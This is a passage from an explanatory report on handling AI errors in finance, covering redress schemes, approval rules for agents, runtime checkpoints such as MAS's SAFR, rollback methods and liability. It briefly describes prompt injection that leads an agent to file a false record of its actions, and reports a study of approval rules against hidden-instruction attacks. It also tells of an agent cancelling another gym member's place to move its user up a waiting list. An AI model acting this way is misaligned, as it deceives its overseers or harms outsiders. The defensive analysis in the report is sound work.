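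Equifax said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that thousands may have been offered less favourable terms. These findings may differ partly because a count of changed decisions can leave out people whose loans were approved at a higher rate.

The Senate letter also criticised Equifax for not alerting consumers. Trade press had reported in May that the company was telling lenders about possible errors, but Equifax did not issue its public statement until August, about four months after the fix. The statement advised people who thought they might be affected to ask their lender. That left customers to raise the problem themselves, though they could not see the mistake because their credit reports looked normal.

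That March, another coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, Equifax discovered 10,000 more duplicates dating back as far as January 2020.

### When the old decision can't be rebuilt

Equifax could recalculate its scores because the underlying files had survived. Its records of customers' disputes were much worse. The CFPB found that staff had to reconstruct the result of an earlier dispute from limited information spread across several systems. In some cases Equifax deleted an entry without keeping any record of it, so nothing prevented the same false debt from returning. It also sometimes let companies overwrite earlier corrections with batches of data.

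In the rent example too, if the lender's database keeps only each customer's latest address and rent, the customer's new details overwrite the March figures when she moves. If the lender hasn't kept her application form either, it can't tell whether the error affected her.

If a supplier has replaced the model, even perfect logs of the old model's inputs and outputs don't show what the decision would have been without the error. The lender can ask the supplier for the old version, which is easier if the contract requires the supplier to keep it.

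If the old version is gone, the lender could train a stand-in on the logged decisions and check how often its decisions match them. A cruder method is to give customers the benefit of the doubt. For example, the lender might treat every refused applicant whose rent it had overstated by more than £100 a month as wrongly refused. It would compensate some people who would have been refused anyway, but it could pay them within weeks.

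### Can a generative model repeat its decision?

A conventional scorecard normally gives the same score for the same inputs, but a generative model, which produces its answer one piece of text at a time, often gives different answers. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each piece partly at random. An engineer can turn off the random selection, but the answers may still vary.

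In September 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. The server handled requests in groups, and the size of the group changed the order in which the hardware added numbers. This caused tiny rounding differences, which occasionally changed a word and then everything after it. When the engineers rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

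A lender that runs its own model can probably make it give the same application the same answer every time, if the lender accepts the cost, but a lender that rents a model over the internet generally can't change the supplier's server software. The test involved long answers about a physicist, not loan applications, and a model that only answers "approve" or "refuse" should vary less. Applicants close to the approval threshold are most likely to get different answers.

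The run with the uncorrected rents is even more important when the model can give different outcomes for identical inputs. If 3% of outcomes change between two identical runs, about 300 of 10,000 applications will change before the lender has corrected anything. The lender could run each case 20 times with the wrong rent and 20 times with the right one. The case is easy if the model refuses the applicant every time with the wrong rent and approves her every time with the right one. If her approvals only rise from 8 to 13, no calculation can establish what would have happened with the right rent, and the lender should probably give her the benefit of the doubt.

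### Mistakes that become training data

Wrongful refusals can also affect people who apply after the fault is fixed. A lender can see whether applicants repay only if it approves them. If it trains a new model in July on the spring's loans, the data will not include the 430 people it wrongly refused. Many of them were tenants with low rents in expensive areas, so the new model will have less evidence that such tenants repay.

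Once a firm has trained a model on such mistakes, it has to correct the data, retrain the model, and compare the new model's decisions with those of the faulty version. If the July model has made 25,000 decisions by the time anyone notices, the firm may have a second group of customers to compensate.

### How long firms must keep the evidence

Record-keeping rules often require firms to keep less than they would need to fully rerun past decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the firms that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. For credit scoring and life and health insurance, these duties start in December 2027.

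In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the consumer their decision. The regulation doesn't specifically mention the version of the model the lender used. Wells Fargo took more than four years to correct its mortgage calculation after noticing the problem, so 25 months can be too short.

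The GDPR requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, but they may keep data to deal with possible legal claims. People in England generally have six years to sue over a contract, so a lender has a good reason to keep records of its lending decisions for about that long. It can keep old model versions for longer if they contain no personal data.

The CFPB's order against Equifax is more specific than most general rules. Equifax must be able to retrieve, from a single record, what the customer sent, how the company that supplied the data replied, what changed in the file and how the dispute ended. It must keep phone recordings for one year and everything else for three. At the roughly 765,000 disputes a month that Equifax was handling, three years of records would cover about 27.5 million disputes. Staff must also be able to export the records for any group of customers, which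 a firm needs to do when it discovers that one fault has affected many people.

### A redress scheme for a whole industry

In English law, damages generally aim to put a person in the position she would have been in if the wrong had not happened. Courts apply this to one claimant at a time. When a problem is widespread, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make firms compensate affected customers without waiting for each one to sue.

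Under section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can order a consumer redress scheme if firms appear to have broken their obligations widely or regularly. Customers must also have suffered, or be at risk of, losses for which a court could give a remedy. The scheme's rules can require each firm to look for affected customers, use a set method to calculate what it owes them, and pay them.

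The FCA made rules for such a scheme for car loans in March 2026, although the scheme is not yet paying out. Lenders paid commission to the dealers who arranged the loans, and some let the dealer raise a customer's interest rate to earn more. Many customers were never told. This was a failure of disclosure, not an AI error, but the FCA, like the lender with the wrong rents, had to work out what each customer would have paid otherwise.

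In most cases, the scheme estimates the customer's loss from the difference in interest rates between loans with adjustable commission and loans with flat fees, according to the FCA (2026). To calculate the loss, it reduces the customer's annual rate by 17% for agreements from April 2014 onwards and by 21% for earlier ones. It then pays the average of the loss and the commission, plus interest.

For example, a customer might have borrowed £10,000 over four years in 2016 at 10%, on a loan that earned the dealer £700. Reducing her rate by 17%, to 8.3%, would have lowered her monthly payments from £251.56 to £244.13, so her estimated loss over the four years is £357. Her compensation before interest is the average of £357 and £700, or about £528.

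If the aim were only to restore her position, she would get £357. The FCA included the commission as a compromise, to respect a Supreme Court judgment about a customer named Johnson. About 90,000 people whose cases closely resemble his would receive the whole commission plus interest.

Caps apply in about a third of the other cases. One cap limits compensation to 90% of the commission plus interest. If the dealer in the example had earned only £350, the average would be £353, but the cap would reduce compensation to £315.

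Many older records are incomplete, so the FCA's *Further information for firms on the Motor Finance Compensation Scheme* (2026) sets out substitutes for missing payment data. A lender must use the customer's actual payments if it has reliable records of them. Otherwise it uses the payment schedule in the contract or, if that is missing too, calculates one from the original rate and term.

If the commission amount is missing, the lender can ask a credit agency or the customer for it, or estimate it from similar customers. If that fails, the lender must use a median set by the FCA. The lender's method must not systematically leave customers worse off than the median would.

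These substitutes can favour the customer. If she repaid a four-year loan after two years but the lender has lost all record of her payments, the calculation assumes that she paid interest for all four years. That seems fair, since the lender was better placed to keep the records.

### The FCA's own calculation error

Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged the scheme in court. The FCA's *PS26/3* (2026) records that the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it by agreement on 2 July. Lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation for now, but they must keep identifying cases. The tribunal will hear the challenges between 16 February and 3 March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026).

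Then, on 26 November, the FCA disclosed that it had mistakenly put a small group of loan agreements in the wrong category when it calculated the compensation, according to LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors*. The FCA expects the effect to average less than £10 per agreement, but that could still total up to £121 million across the 12.1 million eligible agreements.

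Barclays had started offering settlements to some customers when the FCA asked it to pause. Customers who accept a settlement can't claim more later, so an offer based on too low a figure could leave them with too little compensation. Firms should test a compensation formula as carefully as a lending model, because one wrong input in either affects everyone.

### Individual calculations or standard sums

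The best reason to calculate each customer's loss separately is that losses differ so much. If the lender in the rent example paid all 430 wrongly refused applicants £500, the payment would fall more than £500 short of the nurse's loss. The 40 people who found a loan at the same or a lower rate would gain from the mistake, and £500 would hardly help someone who lost months of work.

But individual calculations are expensive and slow. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimates that handling the car-loan cases would cost firms about £8 billion without a scheme and £1.65 billion with one, excluding compensation. That is roughly £660 per eligible agreement without a scheme and £136 with one. The median payment would be £661, so without a scheme firms would spend about as much on deciding a typical case as on compensating the customer.

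Individual claims also favour people who are good at making them. A customer who has kept her loan agreements and can write a clear letter will do better than one with the same losses but no paperwork. A standard sum needs no evidence from the customer, and a firm could pay it automatically. Under the car-loan scheme, though, customers who haven't complained have to respond before they are paid, and the FCA expects about a quarter of those eligible not to take part.

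The best way to compensate customers depends heavily on how many were affected. At £200 of staff time per case, the lender could examine all 600 changed outcomes for £120,000, so it has little excuse for paying everyone the same amount. For 12 million car loans, a formula that uses each customer's own rate and loan amount is a sensible compromise between reviewing every case and making a flat payment.

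A formula is much easier to defend if customers with unusual losses can ask for more. Under the FCA's rather strict scheme, a customer can ask the Financial Ombudsman Service to check whether the lender followed the rules, but she will get a different result only if the lender broke them. In the rent example, the lender could send each of the 430 customers a modest sum straight away and let anyone who lost more claim the rest with evidence. The nurse would need only her two loan quotes and her bank statements to show that she was owed £1,070.

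## Which actions should an AI be allowed to take without approval?

Firms try to decide in advance which actions an AI agent may take without an employee's approval. They require approval for some actions because correcting a mistake for thousands of customers usually costs far more than preventing it. They don't require it for every action because an agent that needs permission for each step saves little work and can easily overload its reviewers.

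### Grading actions by how hard they are to undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five grades and suggests a rule for each. The scale covers agents in any field, so the banking examples below are invented.

| Grade | What it would take to undo the action | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Working out a customer's average spending | Act alone |
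| Restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Moving a purchase from "travel" to "food" in her budget | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Selling £500 of a widely traded fund | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Freezing her account | Ask every time |
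| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Emailing her bank statements to a stranger | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi grade any change to a person's access as "hard to recover", so an account freeze needs approval even though an employee can lift it in seconds.

Grading actions by reversibility alone would be a mistake, because a small irreversible error can matter less than a large one that the firm can fix. Sending £5 to the wrong person is harder to undo than moving £40,000 between a customer's own accounts, but the £40,000 move could make her mortgage payment fail. JPMorganChase told the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in its July *Response to Consultation* that firms should also consider an action's consequences, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. The bank suggests prohibiting some actions, requiring one or two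 people to approve others, and adding further controls to the rest. In *What an AI Agent in Payments Actually Decides*, the payment software company Yuno describes a simpler scheme in which the agent acts alone, acts under supervision or passes the matter to a person.

A firm can't judge how risky an action is from the command's name alone. "Send payment" is fairly harmless if the money goes to the customer's own savings account, but risky if it goes to a builder she has never paid. Waghmare and Sufi's software can take such details into account, and it treats any command it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

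Even with a written scale, people can disagree about the grades. Waghmare and Sufi drafted grades for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, keeping the draft grade for 75, raising it for 67 and lowering it for six. Sufi found too little evidence to grade the other two, both financial tools (one sets up a payment recipient and the other converts currency). For most of the sample, Sufi approved an AI's suggested grades in batches, so the reviewed grades are weak evidence about which grades are right.

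The grades also leave out what happens if the agent waits. If a thief appears to be emptying a customer's account, freezing it will harm the customer if the agent is wrong, but waiting for an employee's approval may mean the money is never recovered. A bank may reasonably let the agent freeze the account without approval in that case, provided an employee reviews the decision within an hour.

### A checkpoint before every action

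On 3 July 2026, MAS and eight companies published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the companies as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. "Runtime" is the moment the agent tries to act, as opposed to when the firm tests it beforehand. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects.

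Under SAFR, an agent can't act directly on a payment or trading system. It first submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes four components that deal with this record:

- *Agent identity* confirms that the request comes from an agent on the firm's register.
- The *controls repository* holds the rules that apply, including the firm's policies, regulations and the customer's own instructions.
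- The *disposition engine* compares the proposed action with those rules and decides what happens to it.
- The *audit log* keeps a record of each decision that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The disposition engine has four possible outcomes. For example, a bank's agent that handles customers' messages might refund a £12 late fee automatically. If the same customer has already had two refunds this year, the agent might still issue the refund but flag it for staff to review later. A £4,000 payment to a new recipient would wait for a person to approve it, and the engine would reject a request to close the account if the bank has never given the agent that power.

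*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that affect the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. The article is partly an advertisement for Treblle, which sells monitoring software. A firm still has to decide how much weight to give each factor.

A flag, like an audit after the event, is useful only if somebody reads it before the reversal window closes. Boksic says the white paper criticises firms for often referring problems to staff through an email or a dashboard warning with no deadline. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were an extreme example. A firm that uses SAFR should set a deadline for each referral and decide what happens to the payment if nobody answers.

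The agent could also submit a false record. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack of this kind could produce a consistent but invented account of what the agent did. This risk affects how a firm should install the checkpoint. Fintech News Singapore reports that either the agent can produce the record itself or a gateway can intercept the commands it sends to other systems. The gateway seems safer because it receives the actual command, although it may have less information about the agent's reasons.

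Member firms have tried SAFR in payments and treasury work, wealth management, and client communication. The payments agents carry out routine transactions within set limits. In the other two areas, agents mostly review documents and draft material for staff, so those trials provide little evidence about irreversible actions. The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore, according to Fintech News Singapore.

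By October, MAS had released free software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with, according to Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026). Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that inspectors will eventually ask firms about SAFR, because they came to ask about earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore.

### Making actions easier to undo

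A firm can often redesign an action so that it falls into a safer grade. The simplest way is to have the agent prepare a *draft*, such as a filled-in payment that goes out only when the customer or an employee sends it. The payments company Stripe uses agents this way in its compliance reviews, where they collect the information and staff make the decision. Amazon Web Services, which supplies the computing, says this cut handling time by 26%, according to The Business Times' *放慢脚步，加快速度* (2026), an article produced in partnership with MAS. A draft protects the customer only if it shows the important details, such as the amount, which was missing from the warning that Citibank's employee clicked through in 2020.

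With a *staged release*, the agent starts with a few customers and continues only after somebody has checked the results. In the earlier example, a broker's agent bought the wrong fund for 70 customers before anyone noticed. If the agent had stopped for a check after the first five, the broker would have had only five trades to correct. A staged release works less well for credit decisions, because a wrongful refusal looks normal and could pass unnoticed at every stage.

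*Spending limits* cap the damage from a mistake but don't prevent it. A limit on each payment isn't enough, since an agent could make 200 payments of £500 and spend £100,000. The firm also needs a limit per customer and per day, and the payment system has to enforce it. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, which the gym presumably hadn't intended. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't undo the cancellation.

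*Delayed execution* gives people time to object. A customer can't cancel a UK instant payment once her bank has received the order, but if an agent schedules the payment for Thursday, she can normally cancel it until the end of Wednesday. An agent that pays her gas bill could schedule each payment two days ahead and send her a message. This only helps if she reads the message, and it doesn't work for a payment due today.

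### Compensating for a task that fails halfway

An agent often performs several actions in a row, and one may fail after earlier ones have taken effect. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, dealt with this problem for database tasks that take hours. A database normally treats a task as all or nothing and locks the records until it is finished, so a long task would keep anyone else who needs those records waiting.

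"Sagas" (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a task into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and writing a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, for each step Tᵢ in advance. The system then guarantees that either every step runs (T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ), or the steps run as far as Tⱼ and the system compensates for them in reverse order (T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁).

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of an earlier action without simply restoring the old data. In the airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the number from before the booking would leave out reservations that other passengers had made since.

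An agent should leave the step that is hardest to undo until last. Suppose it is switching a customer's home insurance. It buys a new policy for £380, sets up the monthly payments and then cancels the old policy. If the payments can't be set up, the agent can cancel the new policy within the 14-day withdrawal period, and the customer would owe about £3 for three days of cover. Her old policy would still be in force. If the agent had cancelled the old policy first, the same failure could have left her house uninsured until the old insurer agreed to take her back.

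Some recent AI systems apply this idea. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model plan the compensating steps along with the task, while STRATUS records what its agents have done and has a separate agent undo it. SagaLLM's model may make mistakes in the compensating steps as well as in the task. *POLAR*'s own method works out how to reverse an action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the prospects of reversing it are too poor.

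### Where a refund falls short

Suppose an agent converts £10,000 of a customer's money into euros by mistake. Her bank sells euros at 1.14 to the pound and buys them back at 1.16, so she receives €11,400 and gets back £9,828 when the agent reverses the exchange. She loses £172 even though the market rate hasn't moved. The bank can easily refund the difference, but someone has to remember to calculate it.

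A full refund can still leave a customer worse off. Suppose an agent withdraws £15,000 from her ISA, a tax-free UK savings account, and the bank returns it all. Unless the account lets her replace withdrawals, the returned money normally counts towards the £20,000 she may pay in that year, so she can add only £5,000 more.

Payments also reveal information. If an agent pays an £85 bill to a divorce lawyer from a couple's joint account instead of the wife's own, a refund adds a second line to the statement but doesn't remove the first, so her husband can still see it. Waghmare and Sufi class disclosure as irreversible for this reason, even if the money is returned.

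### Testing whether undo works

There is still little research on how to undo an AI agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

Resetting an AI agent is much easier than reversing its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always remove recent information from an agent by deleting the latest part of its working text. But if an agent has paid a £900 invoice and its developers reset it to ten minutes earlier, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent and its computing environment together, and by keeping notes from the failed attempt. A bank can't restore the outside world this way, so it needs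 a list of completed payments that survives the reset.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file, using four versions of the file and four situations, for 48 combinations. If nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, all three methods restored it. If a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, putting back a saved copy always erased the colleague's work. A more cautious method put back the copy only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit, so it left this case to a person. The third method, a merge, removes only the agent's edit. It worked every time unless the colleague had edited the same line, in which case it also stopped and waited. When the system couldn't make a backup, it didn't let the agent edit the file.

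They found the same problem in a small database. An agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted the added row. A test that only compared the database before the agent acted and after the deletion would have counted this as a success.

Suppose a bank customer has £1,000, an AI agent wrongly pays out £200, and her wages of £1,900 then arrive. Resetting her balance to £1,000 would cost her £1,700. Adding £200 to her current balance of £2,700 would give her the correct £2,900.

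Waghmare and Sufi also used recordings of an AI agent at work to calculate how often different approval rules would have interrupted it. In 29 of these recordings, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The attacks used instructions hidden in what the agent read.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary tasks | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Successful ordinary tasks with no request, out of 770 |
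|---|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| By grade, and before sending anything to an unapproved destination after reading data | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |

The strictest rule would have held all these attack actions for approval, but it would also have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary tasks the agent completed successfully. Under this rule, a bank whose agents handled 10,000 tasks a day would get about 15,700 approval requests. If each took a minute to review, the bank would need about 37 people working seven hours a day.

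These figures are a guide at best. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Nobody answered the requests, so we can't tell from the recordings how many attacks a reviewer would have stopped. The 11 extra attack actions in the last row count only if visiting a web page is treated as a possible leak. Better backups removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

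### When is a review worth its cost?

To help decide whether an agent can make payments without review, a firm can estimate the average loss if it does. Suppose a share *p* of the agent's payments are wrong, and each wrong payment causes a loss *L*. If the firm discovers a share *q* of these errors in time to recover a share *r* of the loss on each, the average loss per payment is p × L × (1 − qr).

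If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors before the money leaves, the review prevents that share of the loss. It is therefore worth doing if it costs less than

d × p × L × (1 − qr).

In one hypothetical example, an AI makes errors in 1% of decisions, each error loses £5,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. If the firm can't recover any of the money, a review is worth up to 0.7 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £35. If the firm discovers 95% of errors in time and then recovers 98% of the money, qr is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and a review is worth up to £35 × (1 − 0.931), or about £2.40.

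With staff who cost £30 an hour, the same assumptions give these limits on the time to spend on each payment:

| Loss from a wrong payment | Nothing recoverable | 93.1% recovered on average |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 42 seconds | 3 seconds |
| £500 | 7 minutes | 29 seconds |
| £5,000 | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |

A large payment is therefore worth a few minutes of review even if it is recoverable, but nobody can usefully review a £50 payment in three seconds. Finding errors quickly matters as much as being able to reverse them. If the firm found only half of its errors in time, reviewing a recoverable £5,000 payment would be worth about £18 instead of £2.40.

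The rule gives the wrong answer if the firm counts only its own losses. If an error costs a bank £100 and the customer £5,000, the bank will review far too few decisions unless *L* includes the customer's loss.

It also treats each error as separate, although software often repeats the same one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update makes all of the next 10,000 payments wrong. The average loss per payment is the same as before, but the firm now faces a small chance of losing £50 million. Reviewing every payment would be wasteful, because an employee with a 70% chance of spotting the error in each payment would find it 97% of the time by checking three. This assumes that the checks are independent, which would not be true if the screen hid the error and made all 10,000 payments look fine.

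Waiting for approval can also cost customers money. If it costs them an average of £3 each, the review worth £2.40 does more harm than good, even if the firm pays nothing for the reviewer's time. The rule also leaves out the correct payments that reviewers reject. Some actions cause harm that can't sensibly be priced, such as telling an abusive former partner where a customer lives. A firm should require approval for actions like that, or forbid them, without estimating *L*.

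### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The 70% in the example may be optimistic. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms each, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

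Checking a payment is often easier than reading a mammogram, so the figures may not apply to banks. But if a reviewer caught only 20% of errors, the value of the review would fall from £35 to £10.

People seem to have a similar difficulty with loans. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in 2019 by asking people recruited online to predict, with an algorithm's help, whether borrowers would repay. The participants couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm was, and didn't rely on it less when it performed badly. They weren't professional underwriters, who might do better.

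In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave some wrong risk scores to the staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override them. The staff could notice when a score didn't fit because they had other information about the family, whereas an employee who sees only a payment and a green tick has nothing to compare the tick with.

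Making reviewers think before they see the AI's answer can also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in a 2021 study of 199 people. Participants who used these designs relied on wrong suggestions less often than those who only received an explanation, though they also liked these designs least. In a bank, an employee could read the invoice and type in the amount and the payee before the screen shows what the agent proposes.

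JPMorganChase suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent, but a firm can measure *d* more directly by adding known errors to the review queue and ensuring that none take effect. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, the firm can set *d* to 70% in the rule. If they catch only ten, it should probably send them fewer cases.

### Approve first or compensate later?

People who favour approval argue that an agent can do too much damage before anyone notices. The FSB warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported. It proposed that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. On this view, money that has reached a criminal is gone whatever the firm's refund policy, and a customer shouldn't have to lose her savings and be compensated later.

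Those who would rather let agents act and correct mistakes afterwards stress that every approval also takes time and effort, although most actions are right. JPMorganChase accepts that human approval is important for irreversible or high-impact actions. But it told the FSB that effective oversight "need not always require real-time human intervention", and that firms can also use samples, alerts and reviews after the event. Researchers who work on rollback tend to assume that agents will make mistakes, and try to make recovery easy enough for the agent to carry on.

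A middle position is to have software check each action before it happens. Charltons Quantum says SAFR moves control from human sign-off to rules that a machine can enforce, because agents act faster than people can intervene. These checks avoid most of the delay, but they catch only the mistakes that someone has written a rule for. For example, a payment of the right size to an approved builder passes every rule even if the customer has already paid him in cash.

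For small, recoverable sums, compensating customers for errors is clearly better than reviewing every payment. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments of £20 and gets 1% wrong. Repaying the 1,000 affected customers in full would cost £20,000, even if the firm recovers nothing. Reviewing each payment for 30 seconds would cost £25,000 and, if reviewers catch 70% of the errors, save only £14,000.

Account closures, disclosures and large payments to strangers should probably require approval, because the customer may lose something that money can't replace. But the reviewer needs enough time and information to disagree with the agent. Otherwise, the firm pays for a review that does little except delay the action.

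Compensating customers later also depends on the firm finding its own mistakes, because many people who lose £20 won't complain. The firm should spend some of the £25,000 it saved on checking the payments afterwards, and send refunds without being asked.

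## Who bears the loss when a customer's own AI agent makes a mistake?

A firm that uses its own AI agent chooses the agent, sets its limits and is responsible to customers for its mistakes. But when the agent works for the customer, the bank didn't choose it, the shop may not know an agent is involved, and the company that provides it may not be a financial firm.

### What customers can already delegate

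In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that its roughly 27 million funded customers could let AI agents trade shares and make card purchases, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). The trading agent uses a separate account and can spend only what the customer has moved into it. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card features* adds that the customer gets a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

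The agent gets its own virtual card for purchases. The customer sets a spending limit and chooses whether each purchase needs her approval, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*. If she puts $2,000 into the trading account and the agent can't borrow, the most she can lose is $2,000, but if the agent buys the wrong shares, the notification arrives after the trade.

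Meta's personal agent, Muse, reached the UK in November. Meta says it can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*. Google's Gemini and Anthropic now offer more cautious tools, which can read a customer's financial data but can't spend her money, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

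### Permission given once, in advance

A customer who approves each payment sees the shop, the item and the price before she agrees. If she gives permission in advance, she agrees only to a rule, such as "buy a jacket for up to £200", and the agent picks the shop and the item days later. Mills argues that the firm then needs to know not only whether she consented, but also whether her permission is still valid and covers this particular action.

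*The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), by the payment company GoCardless, compares an AI agent's standing permission to a Direct Debit, which also takes money without the customer approving each payment. But the customer knows which company will collect a Direct Debit, whereas an agent may pay a shop she has never heard of. Her bank also guarantees a refund for Direct Debit errors.

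UK and EU rules also assume that a person is present. For many online payments, the bank must check two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that an agent has no fingerprint. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a temporary token that proves the customer passed the checks earlier. However, the bank must normally link the checks to a specific amount and recipient, and nobody knows these in advance if the agent chooses what to buy days later.

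### A £180 coat and a £450 jacket

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a waterproof walking jacket, size 12, for up to £200. It buys a child's coat, age 12, for £180, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered.

Under UK law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way the payer and the bank agreed. The customer gave the agent her card for this purpose and £180 is within her limit, so it is very probable that the payment is authorised and the bank owes her nothing. Chargeback is unlikely to help either, because the coat matched its description.

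Her best remedy is against the shop, because UK customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She would get her £180 back and might lose only the return postage. But this right doesn't cover fresh food, made-to-order goods, or hotel rooms and event tickets for particular dates. If the agent had booked a £180 room for the wrong weekend, she could lose all of it.

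Now suppose the agent finds a jacket advertised at three instalments of £150, mistakes £150 for the full price, and pays £450.

If she had agreed the £200 limit with her bank, for example on a virtual card, the bank should have declined the payment. She then has a strong case that it was unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it. She can't keep both the refund and the jacket.

If she told only the agent about the limit, the law is unsettled. She can say she never agreed to pay £450. The bank can reply that she chose to give the agent a working card, and that it couldn't see a limit she had typed into another company's app. The bank has to prove she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough. Pinsent Masons suggests asking first what the customer allowed the agent to do, and then whether each payment stayed within that. The £450 payment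 would fail at the second stage.

A bank can refuse to refund even an unauthorised payment if the customer was grossly negligent with her security details. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says these rules were designed around human behaviour and don't suit autonomous agents. A customer who gave an agent her full banking password would have a weaker case for a refund than one who gave it a card with a spending limit.

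The customer might also be able to use the refund rule for card payments authorised without knowing the exact amount, such as a hotel or car-hire bill. If the amount turns out higher than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks. The bank could object that her agent saw the exact price, but whether the agent's knowledge counts as hers is untested. EU law raises the same questions, because the UK rules came from an EU directive.

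US law is less favourable to her. For debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who gives someone her credentials is generally responsible for what they do, even outside her instructions, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. This rule stops applying once she tells the bank that the agent is no longer allowed to make payments. Regulators wrote the rule with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card, so a court could treat software differently.

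On a US credit card, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual or apparent authority, which arguably covers the agent. But the customer can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. According to Mondaq, the shop will probably bear the loss in such disputes. Federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so otherwise she depends on the shop's returns policy.

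| How she paid | Wrong item, 180 | Over the limit, 450 |
|---|---|---|
| UK card, with a limit the bank knew about | Authorised; she can usually return the item | Probably unauthorised; the bank should refund it |
| UK card, with a limit only the agent knew about | Authorised; she can usually return the item | Unsettled; she can usually return the item |
| US debit card | Authorised; depends on the shop's returns policy | Generally authorised unless she had already told the bank to stop the agent |
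| US credit card | Authorised; she may be able to dispute it if she rejects the item | Probably authorised; she may be able to dispute it if she rejects the item |

Using an agent may also weaken a customer's protection against a bad seller. When a UK customer pays by credit card for something costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act generally makes the card company liable too if the seller breaks the contract. The consumer group Which? warns that a card company might deny liability if an agent acted as a middleman between the customer and the shop.

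### US banks put the risk on customers

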